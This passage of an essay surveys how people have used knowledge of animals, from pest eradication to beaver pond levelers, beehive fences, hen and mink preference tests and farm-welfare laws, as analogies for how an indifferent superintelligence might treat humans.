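| 2 | 333,333 | 6 | 85.7% |
| 3 | 47,619 | 42 | 97.7% |
| 4 | 1,107 | 1,807 | 99.9% |

The fifth generation contains less than one fly on average, whereas an insecticide that killed 90 percent of each generation would still leave 100 flies. The last insects are the hardest to find with a sprayer, but sterile males look for females themselves, so releasing them becomes more effective as the fly becomes rarer.

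In 1954 the department tested the method on the island of Curaçao and wiped out the fly there within months. The United States had eliminated it by the early 1980s, and joint programs with other governments had pushed it south to Panama by 2006. A plant in Panama then bred sterile flies to maintain a barrier near the Colombian border.

The barrier failed. Cases in Panama rose from about 25 a year to more than 6,500 in 2023, and the fly reached Mexico in November 2024. By September 2025 it had been found less than 70 miles from the Texas border, and the United States had stopped importing live Mexican cattle. The Panama plant could produce only about 100 million sterile flies a week. The American and Mexican governments planned to open a plant in southern Mexico in 2026 that would add 60 to 100 million more a week, and the United States was planning a larger one in Texas.

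This program is hard to grade. It prevents the flies from having offspring by using their drive to mate, which looks like grade 0. But it doesn't poison them, nobody knows whether flies can suffer, and it spares many cattle and deer from being eaten alive.

### False scents and Judas goats

Female moths attract mates with scents called sex pheromones, which males can follow from far away. In 1959 the German chemist Adolf Butenandt identified the first one, which his group had extracted from about half a million silk moths. Fruit growers now hang dispensers of artificial pheromone throughout their orchards. Some males follow false trails, while others become so used to the scent that they stop responding. As a result, fewer females mate and fewer caterpillars get into the fruit. Peter Witzgall and colleagues estimated in 2010 that growers used pheromones to control insects on at least a million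 hectares, a figure that includes methods that lure insects to a poison. Growers like artificial pheromones because they leave little residue on the fruit and still work on moths that have become resistant to insecticides.

Moths may not be sentient, but goats almost certainly are. From 1997 to 2006, conservationists in the Galápagos ran a campaign called Project Isabela to remove the feral goats that were destroying the vegetation that giant tortoises depend on. Hunters killed almost 80,000 on Santiago island and more than 60,000 on northern Isabela. Shooting from helicopters worked well until only a few goats were left, which had learned to hide.

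Goats hate being alone, and the hunters then used this to find them. They fitted captured goats with radio collars and released them, and these "Judas goats" went looking for company. The hunters followed the signal, shot the other goats and left the collared one alive to find the next group. The researcher Karl Campbell and colleagues improved the method with what they called Mata Hari goats, sterilized females with hormone implants that kept them in heat for more than 180 days so that males would come to them. Of the methods in this section, the Judas goat method depends most on understanding what a sociable mammal wants. The hunters cared about some animals, since they were killing the goats for the tortoises' sake, but the goat's desire for company mattered to them only as a way of finding other goats.

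### Whether to wipe out a species on purpose

Genetic engineering could take this further. Normally a parent passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive raises that share to nearly all of them, so even a gene that makes females infertile can spread through a population and could, in principle, eliminate a whole species.

*Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, a 2025 paper in *Science* by the ethicist Gregory Kaebnick and colleagues, concludes that deliberately wiping out a species might be acceptable, but only extremely rarely. It considers the screwworm, the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and invasive rodents. The screwworm is among the stronger candidates because it causes terrible suffering and doesn't seem to play an important ecological role. The reasons against extinction include the value a species may have in itself, the risk of damage to ecosystems,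 and the possibility of solving the problem by less drastic means. A gene drive meant for rats on one island might also escape and spread to places where rats are native.

These are good reasons for caution, but none of them depends on what a screwworm or a rat wants. Someone who accepted all of them could keep a small wild population of screwworms in South America and still suppress the fly everywhere else. Compassion can also support either side, because anyone who cares about cattle has a reason to want the screwworm gone.

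### How far the evidence from pests goes

Official figures cover only a small share of the animals killed as pests. Wildlife Services, the branch of the US Department of Agriculture that deals with troublesome animals, reported killing about 1.75 million animals in 2021, more than half of them starlings. That figure covers only its own operations and leaves out animals killed by homeowners, farmers or private companies. *An assessment of animal welfare impacts* puts the number of rats and mice killed as pests worldwide at many millions a year and possibly billions. The same paper quotes Mason and Littin on the "remarkable paradoxes in the way society treats different classes of animal".

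The record is strong evidence that people can understand an animal very well without accommodating it. Knowledge of rats, flies and goats quickly led to better ways of killing them or preventing them from breeding, as the pessimistic claim predicts. The record is weaker evidence that understanding made people treat these animals worse. Farmers were already poisoning rats with arsenic and strychnine before warfarin, and arsenic also kills rats painfully. In many cases, greater understanding probably changed how many animals people killed more than how much they cared about them.

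The larger problem is that pests are not a random sample of animals. People call an animal a pest because it eats their crops, spreads disease or damages something they value, so in every case they stand to lose a lot by leaving it alone. Few people are fond of the animal, and it usually offers nothing in return. Even someone who gave some weight to a rat's interests might decide that sparing it would do too much harm. The same species fares differently without this conflict, since many people keep rats as pets and look after them well. The history of pest control can therefore help predict what a superintelligence would do if humans were in its way and it did not care about them, but not how likely humans are to be in its way.

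## Cases where people changed their ways to live with troublesome animals

Beavers flood roads, elephants eat maize and wolves kill sheep. People often kill these animals, for much the same reasons they kill rats. In some places, though, people have used what they know about the animals to protect their property without killing them. A few of these methods even let the animals keep most of what they want.

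### Pipes through beaver dams

A pond keeps beavers safe on the way to their food and makes branches easier to move, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *How To Keep Beavers from Plugging Culverts*. When beavers hear running water, they add debris to block it, so anyone who drains a pond by breaking the dam can expect them to repair it.

A device called a pond leveler lowers the water without prompting repairs:

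1. The installer runs a plastic pipe from the bottom of the pond through the dam, and sets the pipe's height at the dam to the water level that people can tolerate.
2. Whenever the pond rises above that level, the extra water flows out through the pipe.
3. The intake sits in a wire cage several meters from the dam, so beavers can't get close enough to notice the flow or plug the hole.

A device that lowers the water level lets the beavers keep their dam and a shallower pond. Wisconsin Watch (2025) reports that it costs $2,000 to $4,000 in the United States, lasts about ten years and needs less than an hour of maintenance a year.

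Taylor and Singleton (2014), in *The Evolution of Flow Devices Used to Reduce Flooding by Beavers*, wrote that the pipes used to prevent this flooding work by deception, spreading out the flow of water so that beavers ignore it. They found no scientific evidence that flowing water makes every beaver build, but trappers have long attracted beavers by increasing the flow.

Glynnis Hood and two colleagues installed 12 levelers in a park in Alberta, Canada, between 2011 and 2013. Beaver State Wildlife (2023), a business that installs such devices, attached their study to its testimony to Oregon's legislature. The levelers cost an average of 899 Canadian dollars each to install and 128 dollars a year to monitor. Park managers estimated that flooding had been costing them 2,803 dollars per site per year, so a typical leveler would have paid for itself in about four months. One stretch of trail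 that had closed on and off for ten years then stayed dry for seven years. The estimate of savings is rough because the park kept poor records of its repairs, but the levelers would still have saved money if it were considerably too high.

Levelers cost less than trapping largely because beavers come back. If one round of trapping got rid of them for good, it would often be cheaper than a leveler. Jakob Shockey, who runs Beaver State Wildlife, told the legislators that a new family may move in within a couple of weeks of trapping. Natural England's *Management of Beaver Impacts* reports that beavers often repopulate areas where people have trapped or culled them.

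The devices don't work everywhere. Beavers sometimes respond by building another dam downstream, so Mike Callahan, a Massachusetts installer, advises lowering a pond no more than necessary. He trapped the beavers instead at 69 sites, 16 percent of those he dealt with, because the land was unsuitable or because the owner would not tolerate beavers or any change in the water level.

The law can push owners toward living with beavers or toward killing them. Massachusetts voters banned foothold traps in 1996, and after conflicts with beavers increased, the town of Billerica hired Callahan to install devices at 43 places where it had traditionally trapped. Isthmus reports that one Wisconsin landowner was billed more than $10,000 for a consultant to get through the permit process, although a grant offset the bill. Supporters of the devices there say the rules steer people toward killing beavers.

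People don't seem to need affection for animals to accommodate them. Shockey told the legislators that many of his clients care only about saving money. For such a client, w is zero, and he accommodates the beavers because R is greater than C.

### Bees against elephants

An elephant's hide protects most of its body from bees, but they can sting it around the eyes, in the mouth and on the trunk. Elephants that hear disturbed bees shake their heads, throw dust and rumble to warn others, according to the University of Oxford (2024). The zoologist Lucy King designed a fence that uses this fear. Farmers hang beehives from posts around a field and connect them with wire, so an elephant pushing against the wire rocks the hives and brings out the bees.

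In an early field trial, King, Douglas-Hamilton and Vollrath compared 17 Kenyan farms partly surrounded by hives with 17 neighboring farms that had only thorn barriers (*Beehive fences as effective deterrents for crop-raiding elephants*). Over two years, elephants got into the farms 32 times, only once through a beehive fence. The comparison may overstate how well the fences work, since an elephant that turned away from the bees could have eaten a neighbor's crops instead.

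Elephants broke through the fences more often in later trials. *Beehive fences as a multidimensional conflict-mitigation tool for farmers coexisting with elephants* (King, Lala and colleagues, 2017) reports that 48 of the 238 elephants that approached fenced farms broke through. *Impact of drought and development on the effectiveness of beehive fences* (King, Tiller and colleagues, 2024) is the longest study, covering nine years. In the peak growing seasons from 2014 to 2020, 3,027 elephants approached, and the fences turned back an average of 86.3 percent a year. Across all seasons, the average was 76 percent.

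Beehive fences deter elephants only while bees live in the hives. A drought cut the number of occupied hives by 75 percent in 2017, and honey production suffered for three more years. The University of Oxford's *Beehive fences effectively reduce human-elephant conflict* reports that the study's 365 hives produced a ton of honey, which sold for $2,250. That is about $6 per hive, so a fence is worth having mainly for the crops it saves.

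Killing an elephant to save a maize field is a crime in Kenya, so comparing this with the cost of killing one would be unfair. The farmer's legal alternatives are to guard the field at night, which is dangerous, or to lose the crop.

A beehive fence also gives an elephant less than a leveler gives a beaver, because the elephant came for maize and leaves without it. King's method uses the elephant's fear of bees to keep it from the maize, much as rat-catchers used what rats like to catch them, but the elephant is not harmed.

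### Guarding sheep from wolves in Idaho

In 2007 the Phantom Hill wolf pack killed sheep and guard dogs in the mountains near Ketchum, Idaho. Officials would normally have shot some or all of the pack. Local residents, many of whom enjoyed watching these wolves, strongly objected, and a coalition of ranchers, officials and conservationists tried to protect the sheep without killing any wolves. Their effort became the Wood River Wolf Project.

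*Adaptive use of nonlethal strategies for minimizing wolf–sheep conflict in Idaho* (Stone, Breck and colleagues, 2017) describes seven years of using nonlethal methods to protect sheep from wolves. Field staff tracked the wolves and told herders where they were. In the early years a guard stayed with each band of sheep from dusk to dawn. The project encouraged ranchers to use at least three guard dogs per band. When wolves came close, people used spotlights, air horns and pistols loaded with blanks. Sometimes they penned the sheep behind a rope hung with colored flags, which wolves are reluctant to cross.

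Nearly every part of the method relied on knowing how wolves behave. Staff varied the lights and noises because wolves get used to a threat that never hurts them. Where possible, herders changed routes to avoid places where wolves were raising pups. They also tried to keep guard dogs away from dens in spring, when wolves attack strange dogs. A deterrent could fail if people misjudged the wolves. One Idaho rancher hung his flags too high, and the wolves walked underneath.

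From 2008 to 2014, wolves killed 30 sheep in the protected area and 314 in nearby areas without the extra protection. More sheep grazed in the nearby areas, and for longer, but after adjusting for that, Stone and colleagues still found losses about 3.5 times higher there. Officials and ranchers killed no wolves in the protected area, although hunters and poachers killed some of the wolves that ranged there.

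In 2014 protection cost about a dollar per sheep, but by a rough calculation it cost far more per sheep saved. At the rate of loss outside the protected area, wolves would have killed about 120 sheep inside it over the seven years, so the project saved about 13 a year. Most years it cost between $22,000 and $48,000, or roughly $1,700 to $3,700 for each sheep saved, many times what a sheep is worth. The true figure could be lower, because the guards also kept off coyotes and because officials were killing wolves outside the area, which probably reduced losses there.

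Killing wolves is expensive too. The Spokesman-Review, which Stone and colleagues cite, reported in 2015 that a new state board had spent $140,000 to kill 31 wolves, about $4,500 each. Another pack often moves into the empty territory and starts killing livestock within two years. But killing may work in the short run. In 2011 and 2014 the unprotected area lost livestock at a lower rate than the protected one, possibly because officials and hunters had removed so many wolves.

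The study is weaker evidence than its totals suggest, because it did not assign areas at random and its lead author worked for Defenders of Wildlife, the conservation group that helped run and fund the project. According to the paper, its results should be interpreted cautiously. A Defenders of Wildlife press release made the bolder claim that nonlethal techniques were more effective than the accepted lethal ones.

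Still, the project changed what some ranchers did. All but one had resisted it at first, but they later asked for it to continue. In 2009, staff mistakenly left a band of sheep unguarded, and wolves killed more than a dozen in one night. Defenders of Wildlife (2012) recounts that the rancher, a former president of the Idaho Woolgrowers Association, took responsibility for the loss and asked officials not to kill the wolves.

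### The weevils of Saint-Julien

One odd attempt to make room for a pest took place in Savoy, in what is now southeastern France. In 1545 the wine-growers of Saint-Julien complained to a church court about greenish weevils that were eating their vines. The judge declined to act rashly, saying that God had made the earth bear fruit for insects as well as people. He told the villagers to pray, repent and pay their tithes. The local priest certified that they had held the services and that the weevils had then disappeared.

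The weevils came back, and in 1587 the villagers sued again. The court appointed lawyers for the insects. The defense cited Genesis, in which God gives every green plant to the creatures that creep on the earth. The villagers' lawyer replied that God had made animals to serve people.

The case dragged on. On June 29 the villagers met after mass and voted to give the weevils some land of their own. They described its plants and boundaries in detail. They kept the right to cross it, use its springs, mine its ochre and shelter there in wartime, as long as they didn't spoil the weevils' food. In return they asked the court to order the weevils out of the vineyards on pain of excommunication. The weevils' lawyer turned the offer down because the land was too barren, and the judge sent experts to look at it.

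Nobody knows what he decided, because the end of the record is missing. Discover Wildlife notes that there is no evidence for the popular story that the weevils ate the last page.

The record documents the lawyers' work well. Twenty-nine leaves survived in the village archives, and a historian printed them in 1846. A note in the margin lists three florins for the experts' visit. The record doesn't show that the villagers handed over the land, and it can't show that any weevils moved there.

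Unlike the rat-catchers, the villagers took the animals' claim to food seriously but misunderstood the animals, thinking that a court order could make weevils move. They also had no good way to kill the weevils, so it is hard to know whether they would have been as generous if they had had insecticide.

### Britain's bans on glue traps

A glue trap is a sticky board that holds a mouse or rat until someone kills it or it dies, which can take many hours. It was obvious that the animal was struggling to get away, but the traps remained popular because they were cheap and easy to use.

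Wales banned glue traps in October 2023, with no exemption for professionals. England's Glue Traps (Offences) Act 2022 came into force in July 2024 and makes it a crime to set one for rodents without a license. Only pest controllers can get a license, and only to protect public health or safety when no other satisfactory method exists. The act doesn't ban selling the traps. Scotland's parliament passed its own ban in 2024.

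People who once used glue traps can now use snap traps, live traps or poison, or block the holes. Good figures on which they chose are hard to find, and the choice matters a great deal to the mouse. A householder who switched from glue to a slow anticoagulant poison may have obeyed the law without sparing the mouse much suffering.

England's exemption for glue traps shows how much inconvenience its lawmakers would accept to spare rats from suffering. If a rat gets into a hospital and nothing else will catch it, a glue trap can be used despite the suffering it causes. Wales accepts a little more inconvenience by making hospitals manage without glue traps, though both countries still allow people to kill rats.

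### What made people give way

| Case | What the animal got | Cheaper than killing? | Did the law require it? | Did affection matter? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver pipes | Its life, its dam and a shallower pond | Often | Rarely, though trap bans helped | Not for many owners | 2 |
| Beehive fences | Its life, but no maize | No lawful comparison | The law forbids killing, but doesn't require fences | Probably more among supporters abroad than among farmers | 1 |
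| Wood River | Its life and quieter den sites, but no sheep | Unclear | No | Yes, from the start | 2 for ranchers, perhaps 3 for donors |
| Saint-Julien | An offer of land | No good way to kill | The villagers volunteered it during a lawsuit | No sign of it | Unknown |
| Glue trap bans | A quicker death, at best | Killing continued | Yes | Little for rats and mice | 1 |

Only Wood River comes close to grade 3. Donors, the county and a federal agency helped pay for it, and by the rough calculation above they spent far more than the sheep were worth. But the people who defended the Phantom Hill pack already liked those wolves. The field staff's knowledge of wolves made it easier to act on that affection, but nothing in the study suggests that the knowledge created it.

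In most of these cases, understanding the animal lowered C, the cost of sparing it, but the reason for wanting to spare it came from somewhere else. The beaver pipes show that a lower C can be enough even for someone who doesn't care about the animal, which makes them the most hopeful precedent here for humans facing an indifferent superintelligence. But pipes beat trapping mainly where new beavers keep arriving, and if a superintelligence removed all the humans from a place it wanted, others might never replace them.

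### Which cases get written up

People are more likely to publish a method that worked, and many of those who publish have a stake in it. Callahan sells beaver devices, King has spent years developing her beehive fences, and Defenders of Wildlife wanted the wolves to live. Callahan also reported giving up one kind of culvert fence after 30 percent of them failed, and King's team published the drought losses. But a farmer who took down the hives after they stood empty for a year is unlikely to have written a paper about it.

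Selection bias also hides cases of tolerance. Government trappers count the animals they kill, but someone who puts up with a wet corner of a field because beavers live there leaves no record. Tolerance of such small losses may be much more common than the literature suggests.

A survey of everyone who faces the same problem is a better guide than either kind of story. Hood and colleagues contacted 64 local governments and park districts in Alberta, and 52 replied. Ten relied entirely on killing beavers. Only three had ever used a pond leveler, and only once or twice. Some of the 52 were in dry country with few beavers, so the share that had used levelers would be somewhat higher among places with a serious problem. Even so, pond levelers had hardly spread, although they spared the animals and appeared to save money.

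## Tests of what farm animals want, and what farming did with the results

Farm animals provide a more direct test than beavers or wolves. Since the early 1970s, scientists have run experiments to find out what hens, mink and other farmed animals want, and how much they want it. Laws and industry figures show what people did with the results.

### A committee's guess about wire floors

In 1964 Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* described how farmers kept hens in stacked wire cages and calves in narrow crates. After a public outcry, the British government appointed a committee under the zoologist Rogers Brambell, which reported in 1965. Its best-known proposal was that every farm animal should at least have room to turn around, groom itself, get up, lie down and stretch its limbs. The committee did not recommend banning cages for hens, but it recommended replacing cage floors of thin hexagonal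 chicken wire, which its members thought uncomfortable, with a heavier rectangular mesh.

In 1973 Barry Hughes and A. J. Black let hens choose between floors. The hens preferred thin hexagonal wire to the mesh Brambell's committee had recommended, probably because the closer wires support a hen's foot at more points. The committee had sympathy for hens (in the earlier notation, its w was above zero) but had misjudged what they wanted (its estimate of B was wrong), much as the villagers of Saint-Julien misjudged weevils.

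An experiment like this shows only which option an animal likes better. A hen might dislike both floors, or hardly care. Habit can also affect the choice. When Marian Dawkins offered hens a choice between a battery cage and an outdoor run in the 1970s, those used to cages chose the cage at first, then switched to the run after a few trials.

### What a hen will pay for a nest

To find out how much an animal wants something, researchers make it work for access, and they call the effort a price. One method uses a door that a hen has to push. *The push-door for measuring motivation in hens* describes a version in which a computer measures how hard and how long she pushes, and opens the door once

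force × time

reaches a set amount. She can get there with one big push or several small ones. Researchers checked the method with food and found that hens took longer to reach the threshold when they were less hungry, as one would expect if pushing reflects desire.

Cooper and Appleby (2003), in *The value of environmental resources to domestic hens*, compared how much hens value a nest with how much they value food. They trained 12 hens to open a locked door, which at first took 10 newton-seconds of work, about the same as pressing with the weight of a one-kilogram bag for a second. In one test, the door led to an enclosed nest box, and each hen reached it 80, 60, 40 or 20 minutes before she was due to lay. In the other, it led back to her home pen, where there was food, after she had gone hours without any. Hens about to lay valued the nest more than they valued food after four hours without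 eating.

Four hours without food is far from starvation, and a hen needs a nest for only a short part of the day. But she lays on most days, and the experiment is hard to explain if nests don't matter to her. Hens without a suitable nest site often pace more and sit less before laying, according to *Dichotomy in choice of nest characteristics by caged laying hens*, which cites studies from as early as 1972. Olsson and Keeling reported in 2002 that hens will also push open a weighted door to reach a perch at night.

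### The end of the bare cage in Europe

A conventional battery cage has no nest, no perch and nothing to scratch in. When each hen has less than roughly 560 square centimeters of floor, stress and deaths rise and hens lay fewer eggs on average. But adding a hen can still raise the cage's total output. If five hens lay 300 eggs a year each, and a sixth would lower the average to 280, the total rises from 1,500 eggs to 1,680. The farmer profits if the extra eggs sell for more than the extra hen and her feed cost. So a farmer who wants eggs has more reason to protect the flock's output than the welfare of any one hen.

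In 1999 the European Union adopted a directive that banned bare battery cages from January 2012. It still allowed "enriched" cages that gave each hen at least 750 square centimeters, about a fifth more than a sheet of A4 paper, along with a nest, a perch and some litter. Researchers studying nests and perches had helped develop such cages. This is a grade 2 accommodation because the hen gets several of the things she pushes doors for, and the farmer keeps most of the savings of a cage. Producers in about half of the member countries missed the deadline, despite more than twelve years' notice.

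Enriched cages held 135.2 million hens in 2025, or 34.5 percent of the EU's flock, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026). In the United States, where most states still allow bare cages, more than half of hens were in cages at the start of 2025.

Europe has been slow to get rid of its remaining cages. Compassion in World Farming, an animal welfare group, started a petition against them in 2018, and almost 1.4 million people signed. In 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023. It missed the deadline, and the organizers sued. On November 25, 2026, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty by leaving an expired timetable in place.

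The ruling does less for hens than the campaigners' celebrations suggested. According to the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026), the Commission has to publish a new timetable only while it still intends to act. The institute worries that officials will respond by making fewer promises with dates.

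The Commission does seem to intend to ban cages for hens. Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026) reports that the Commission promised in its July livestock strategy to propose new rules for hens and meat chickens by the end of 2026 and for pigs by July 2027, but left out ducks and rabbits, which the petition had covered. FarmingUK describes a leaked draft that the Commission was expected to present on December 9. Under the draft, new and refurbished egg farms would have to go cage-free within a year of the law taking effect, and existing ones would get 12 years, perhaps until 2040. Britain had proposed January 2032 for its own ban, and neither plan was final.

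### Mink that worked to swim

Fur farmers have kept mink in small wire cages for about a century. They used to point out that their mink were healthy and bred well, which suggested that the animals had adapted to cages. A 1999 review, *The welfare of farmed mink (Mustela vison) in relation to housing*, replied that many farmed animals breed successfully despite severe welfare problems. It also noted that early research on farmed mink was mostly about reproduction, which fits the pessimistic claim that people study animals mainly to get more out of them.

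Wild mink swim and dive for food. Georgia Mason, who later compared methods of killing rats, tested whether farmed mink still want to, and published the results with two colleagues as Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*. A draft of the paper, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, sets out the experiment:

1. The researchers housed eight male and eight female mink separately, each in an ordinary farm cage with food and a nest box.
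2. From the cage, a mink could enter seven compartments. They held a shallow pool, a raised platform, a second nest, toys, a tunnel, and new objects such as traffic cones that changed every day. The seventh was empty, to show how much the mink valued extra space.
3. Each week the researchers changed the weight on the doors, from nothing up to 1.25 kilograms, and recorded every visit.

They then calculated the value of each compartment in four ways. Total expenditure adds up all the work a mink did to get in. The reservation price is the heaviest door it would push. Consumer surplus, which economists use for human shoppers, is the area under a graph of visits against price. Elasticity measures how quickly visits fall as the price rises:

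elasticity = change in log(visits) ÷ change in log(price).

Suppose that doubling the weight a mink must push cuts its visits to its toys from 20 a day to 10, and its visits to the pool from 20 to 18. The elasticity is −1 for the toys and about −0.15 for the pool. An elasticity close to zero means the animal visits almost as often despite the extra effort, much as people keep buying bread when its price rises.

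The pool ranked highest on all four measures. The researchers then shut 14 of the mink out of one compartment at a time, for a day each, and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. Cortisol rose by 34 percent when the mink lost the pool and by 50 percent when they lost their food. It did not rise when they lost the second nest or the empty compartment. These mink came from stock bred in captivity for more than seventy generations.

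The cortisol result is less certain than the door-pushing result. Mink that became more active without the pool also had more cortisol, so some of the rise may reflect exercise. These mink had also been using a pool for weeks, and an animal may miss something it has lost more than something it never had. Years later, when Vinke, Hansen and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *To swim or not to swim*, researchers still disagreed about what the desire to swim meant.

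### Fur bans without the experiment

Scientific American's *How to Keep Mink Happy* suggested that the findings could influence how people treat animals kept for human use. But Britain's parliament had banned fur farming in November 2000, a few months before the paper appeared. Only about a dozen British fur farms were left by then. Ministers defended the ban on grounds of public morality, arguing that it was wrong to raise animals just for their fur.

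Germany later required farmers to give mink swimming water and much more space. The industry was unwilling to pay for what the mink wanted, and the country's last fur farm closed in 2019. Such a closure stops farmers from breeding more mink for small cages, but it does nothing else for the mink.

In July 2025 the EU's food safety agency reached a stronger conclusion than Mason's group had. It found that cages prevent mink, foxes, raccoon dogs and chinchillas from meeting basic behavioral needs, and that farmers could not prevent or much reduce most of the resulting harm without giving up the cages (HERBIVORE CLUB, 2026, *Denmark Is Finally Ending Mink Fur Farming*).

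The Commission had this assessment and a petition with 1.5 million signatures when it missed its March 2026 deadline for deciding on an EU-wide ban. The Brussels Times' *European Commission delays proposal on fur ban amid Ombudsman inquiry on transparency* (2026) reports that a leaked document favored welfare standards for each species over a ban and cited the economic cost to the regions that still produce fur. The Commission had still not announced a decision by late September, according to Euractiv's *Des députés européens montent au créneau pour faire interdire les élevages* (2026).

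Denmark, once the world's largest producer of mink fur, is ending mink farming for a different reason. In 2020 its government ordered all farmed mink killed to contain a variant of the coronavirus, and few farmers resumed. In 2025 the EU listed mink as an invasive species, which will make keeping them illegal from August 2027 unless a government obtains an exemption. Denmark's government announced in October 2026 that it would not ask for one, and the seven remaining farms have until August 2029 to close. Bulgaria's parliament voted 173 to 0 to ban fur farming in November 2026, but the country's last fur farm had already closed in early 2025, according to HERBIVORE CLUB's *Bulgaria Votes to Ban Fur Farming* (2026).

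### Sow stalls and Proposition 12

Many pig farmers keep pregnant sows in metal stalls about as wide as the sow, where she can stand and lie down but not turn around. Farmers defend the stalls on welfare grounds, because sows kept in groups fight over food and a stall protects the weaker ones. Better feeding systems and more space also reduce fighting but cost more.

Britain banned sow stalls in 1999. The EU adopted a partial ban in 2001 that took effect in 2013. Farmers there can still use stalls for the first four weeks of pregnancy, and the ban does not cover the crates in which sows give birth.

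In the United States, voters in individual states made most of the changes. California's Proposition 12, which passed in 2018 with 63 percent of the vote, covers hens, breeding pigs and veal calves. *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill*, a campaign page, quotes the law as forbidding confinement that stops an animal from "lying down, standing up, fully extending its limbs, or turning around freely". Brambell's committee asked for nearly the same thing in 1965. The law also sets minimum floor areas and requires cage-free housing for hens.

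Proposition 12 applies to meat and eggs sold in California, wherever the animals lived. California buys almost all of its pork from other states, so most of the farmers who had to rebuild their barns could not vote on it. The National Pork Producers Council argued that the law unconstitutionally burdened trade between states, but the Supreme Court rejected the challenge 5 to 4 in May 2023. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote, in a part of the opinion that two other justices joined, that judges have no good way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty.

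Estimates of those costs vary by source. Sentient Media reports that the council and almost 400 other organizations told Congress that compliance can raise barn costs by 25 to 40 percent and operating costs per pig by 15 percent. A House committee put the cost of building new housing at more than $4,500 per sow. But some farmers profit. Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer who campaigns against repealing the law, gets about 5 percent more for hogs he sells in California, according to *'If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market'* (Moynihan, 2026). The law gave farmers like him a return, R, on housing their sows better, and therefore a reason to defend the law.

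The industry's allies in Congress tried to override such laws with the Save Our Bacon Act, which would stop a state from applying its housing rules to pork from elsewhere. The House included it in the farm bill it passed in April 2026 by 224 votes to 200. The Senate's agriculture committee left it out of its version in September (Amundson and Block, 2026). On December 6, negotiators for both chambers released an agreed text without it (Cameron, 2026, *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China*). Congress had until December 11 to pass the bill.

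The fight has continued in the courts too:

- In July 2026 a federal court dismissed most of the claims that Triumph Foods, a Missouri pork company, had brought against Proposition 12. The remaining claims went ahead, as Neeley (2026), in *Prop 12 lawsuit survives key ruling*, reports.
- In October a federal judge dismissed the Justice Department's suit against Michigan's ban on eggs from caged hens. Arney (2026), in *Federal judge dismisses Department of Justice lawsuit over Michigan's cage-free egg law*, explains that the judge found the federal government had no standing to sue and did not decide whether the ban was lawful.
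- Another federal judge let a similar suit against California's egg law continue, but allowed the state to appeal on the question of standing (Law360's *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*).
- In November a state judge struck down Arizona's cage-free egg rule after rejecting the agriculture department's claim to broad regulatory powers, according to Fischer (2026), in *Judge axes Arizona's cage-free egg rule*.

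The egg rulings all concerned who may sue or who may make the rules. No judge had to decide what a hen wants.

### Calm cattle on the way to slaughter

Temple Grandin, an animal scientist at Colorado State University, started designing cattle-handling equipment in the 1970s. She got down into the chutes to see what the cattle saw. They balk at dangling chains, shadows, reflections and people moving ahead of them, so she removed these or hid them behind solid walls. Cattle also tend to turn back toward where they came from. In her curved chutes, they seem to be heading back while they walk toward the stunner, and they can't see the end until they are nearly there.

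A frightened steer stops or turns, which holds up the line. Workers then use electric prods, which frighten it more. Calm cattle keep walking, bruise less and yield better meat. A large American plant can kill more than 300 cattle an hour, so even a few stoppages are expensive. Plants therefore had a financial reason to buy the equipment, even without a law requiring it, and Grandin estimates that it handles about half the cattle in the United States and Canada.

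Profit alone did not make the plants careful. In Grandin's 1996 survey, only three of ten beef plants stunned at least 95 percent of cattle with the first shot. In 1999 McDonald's began auditing its suppliers with her scoring system and could drop those that failed, and about nine in ten plants then reached that level. The knowledge and equipment were available before the audits, but the risk of losing McDonald's as a customer was a stronger incentive than the harm of badly stunning a few cattle.

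This is grade 1. The cattle spend their last minutes with less fear, but they still die, and the plant probably kills more of them per hour than a worse one would. Grandin cares about cattle, and her designs came from unusually close attention to what frightens them. But a plant manager who put no weight on their fear could have bought the same chute for its speed. The methods used to catch goats and rats relied on similar knowledge of behavior, but here calming the animal happened to be the cheapest way to move it.

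### Whether the science caused the reforms

| What the animals wanted | Early evidence or recommendation | What people did | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hens: a nest | Signs of frustration without one, 1972 | EU required nests in cages, adopted 1999, in force 2012 | 27 years to adopt, 40 to take effect |
| Sows: room to turn around | Brambell report, 1965 | EU limited stalls, adopted 2001, in force 2013 | 36 years to adopt, 48 to take effect |
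| Mink: water to swim in | Mason and colleagues, 2001 | No EU requirement by late 2026 | 25 years so far |
| Cattle: nothing alarming in the chute | Grandin's observations, 1970s | Many plants changed without a law, then customers audited them | Short where it paid |

The mink experiment came too late to have caused Britain's fur ban. Preference tests also seem unlikely to have played a large role in Proposition 12, because its central standard is older than the tests and people can see without an experiment that a sow in a stall can't turn around. Harrison's book moved the British public by describing how farmers kept animals, with little experimental evidence about what the animals wanted.

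The EU's 1999 directive is the best case for the opposite view. It relies on a scientific committee's opinion that battery cages could not meet some of hens' needs, and it requires a nest, a perch and litter, which researchers had shown hens value. Without that research, lawmakers might have required only bigger cages. The experiments probably influenced what the reforms contained more than whether they happened, because most of the pressure for reform came from campaigners and voters who already disliked seeing animals in cages.

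Who had to pay for a reform predicts the pattern fairly well. Britain had about a dozen fur farms to close, and Bulgaria had none. Californians passed most of the cost of new pig barns to farmers elsewhere, though they also pay more for pork. Where a large industry had to pay, reform took decades, came with exemptions and sometimes missed its deadline. How strongly the animals wanted something predicts much less. Few mink ever got a pool, although by the researchers' measures they wanted one very badly.

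But a reform can cost little in total and still be delayed for a long time. The leaked EU draft puts the extra cost of its egg rules at about 0.3 euro cents per egg, a third of which is for ending the killing of male chicks. If a hen lays 300 eggs a year, the other 0.2 cents comes to 60 cents per hen. Even if the figure is an average over all EU eggs, including those already cage-free, the total would be about 235 million euros a year, or roughly 50 cents for each person in the EU. Shoppers would barely notice that cost, but egg farmers with loans on cage barns would, and the 12-year transition is mainly for them.

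## Which animals the law protects, and for what reasons

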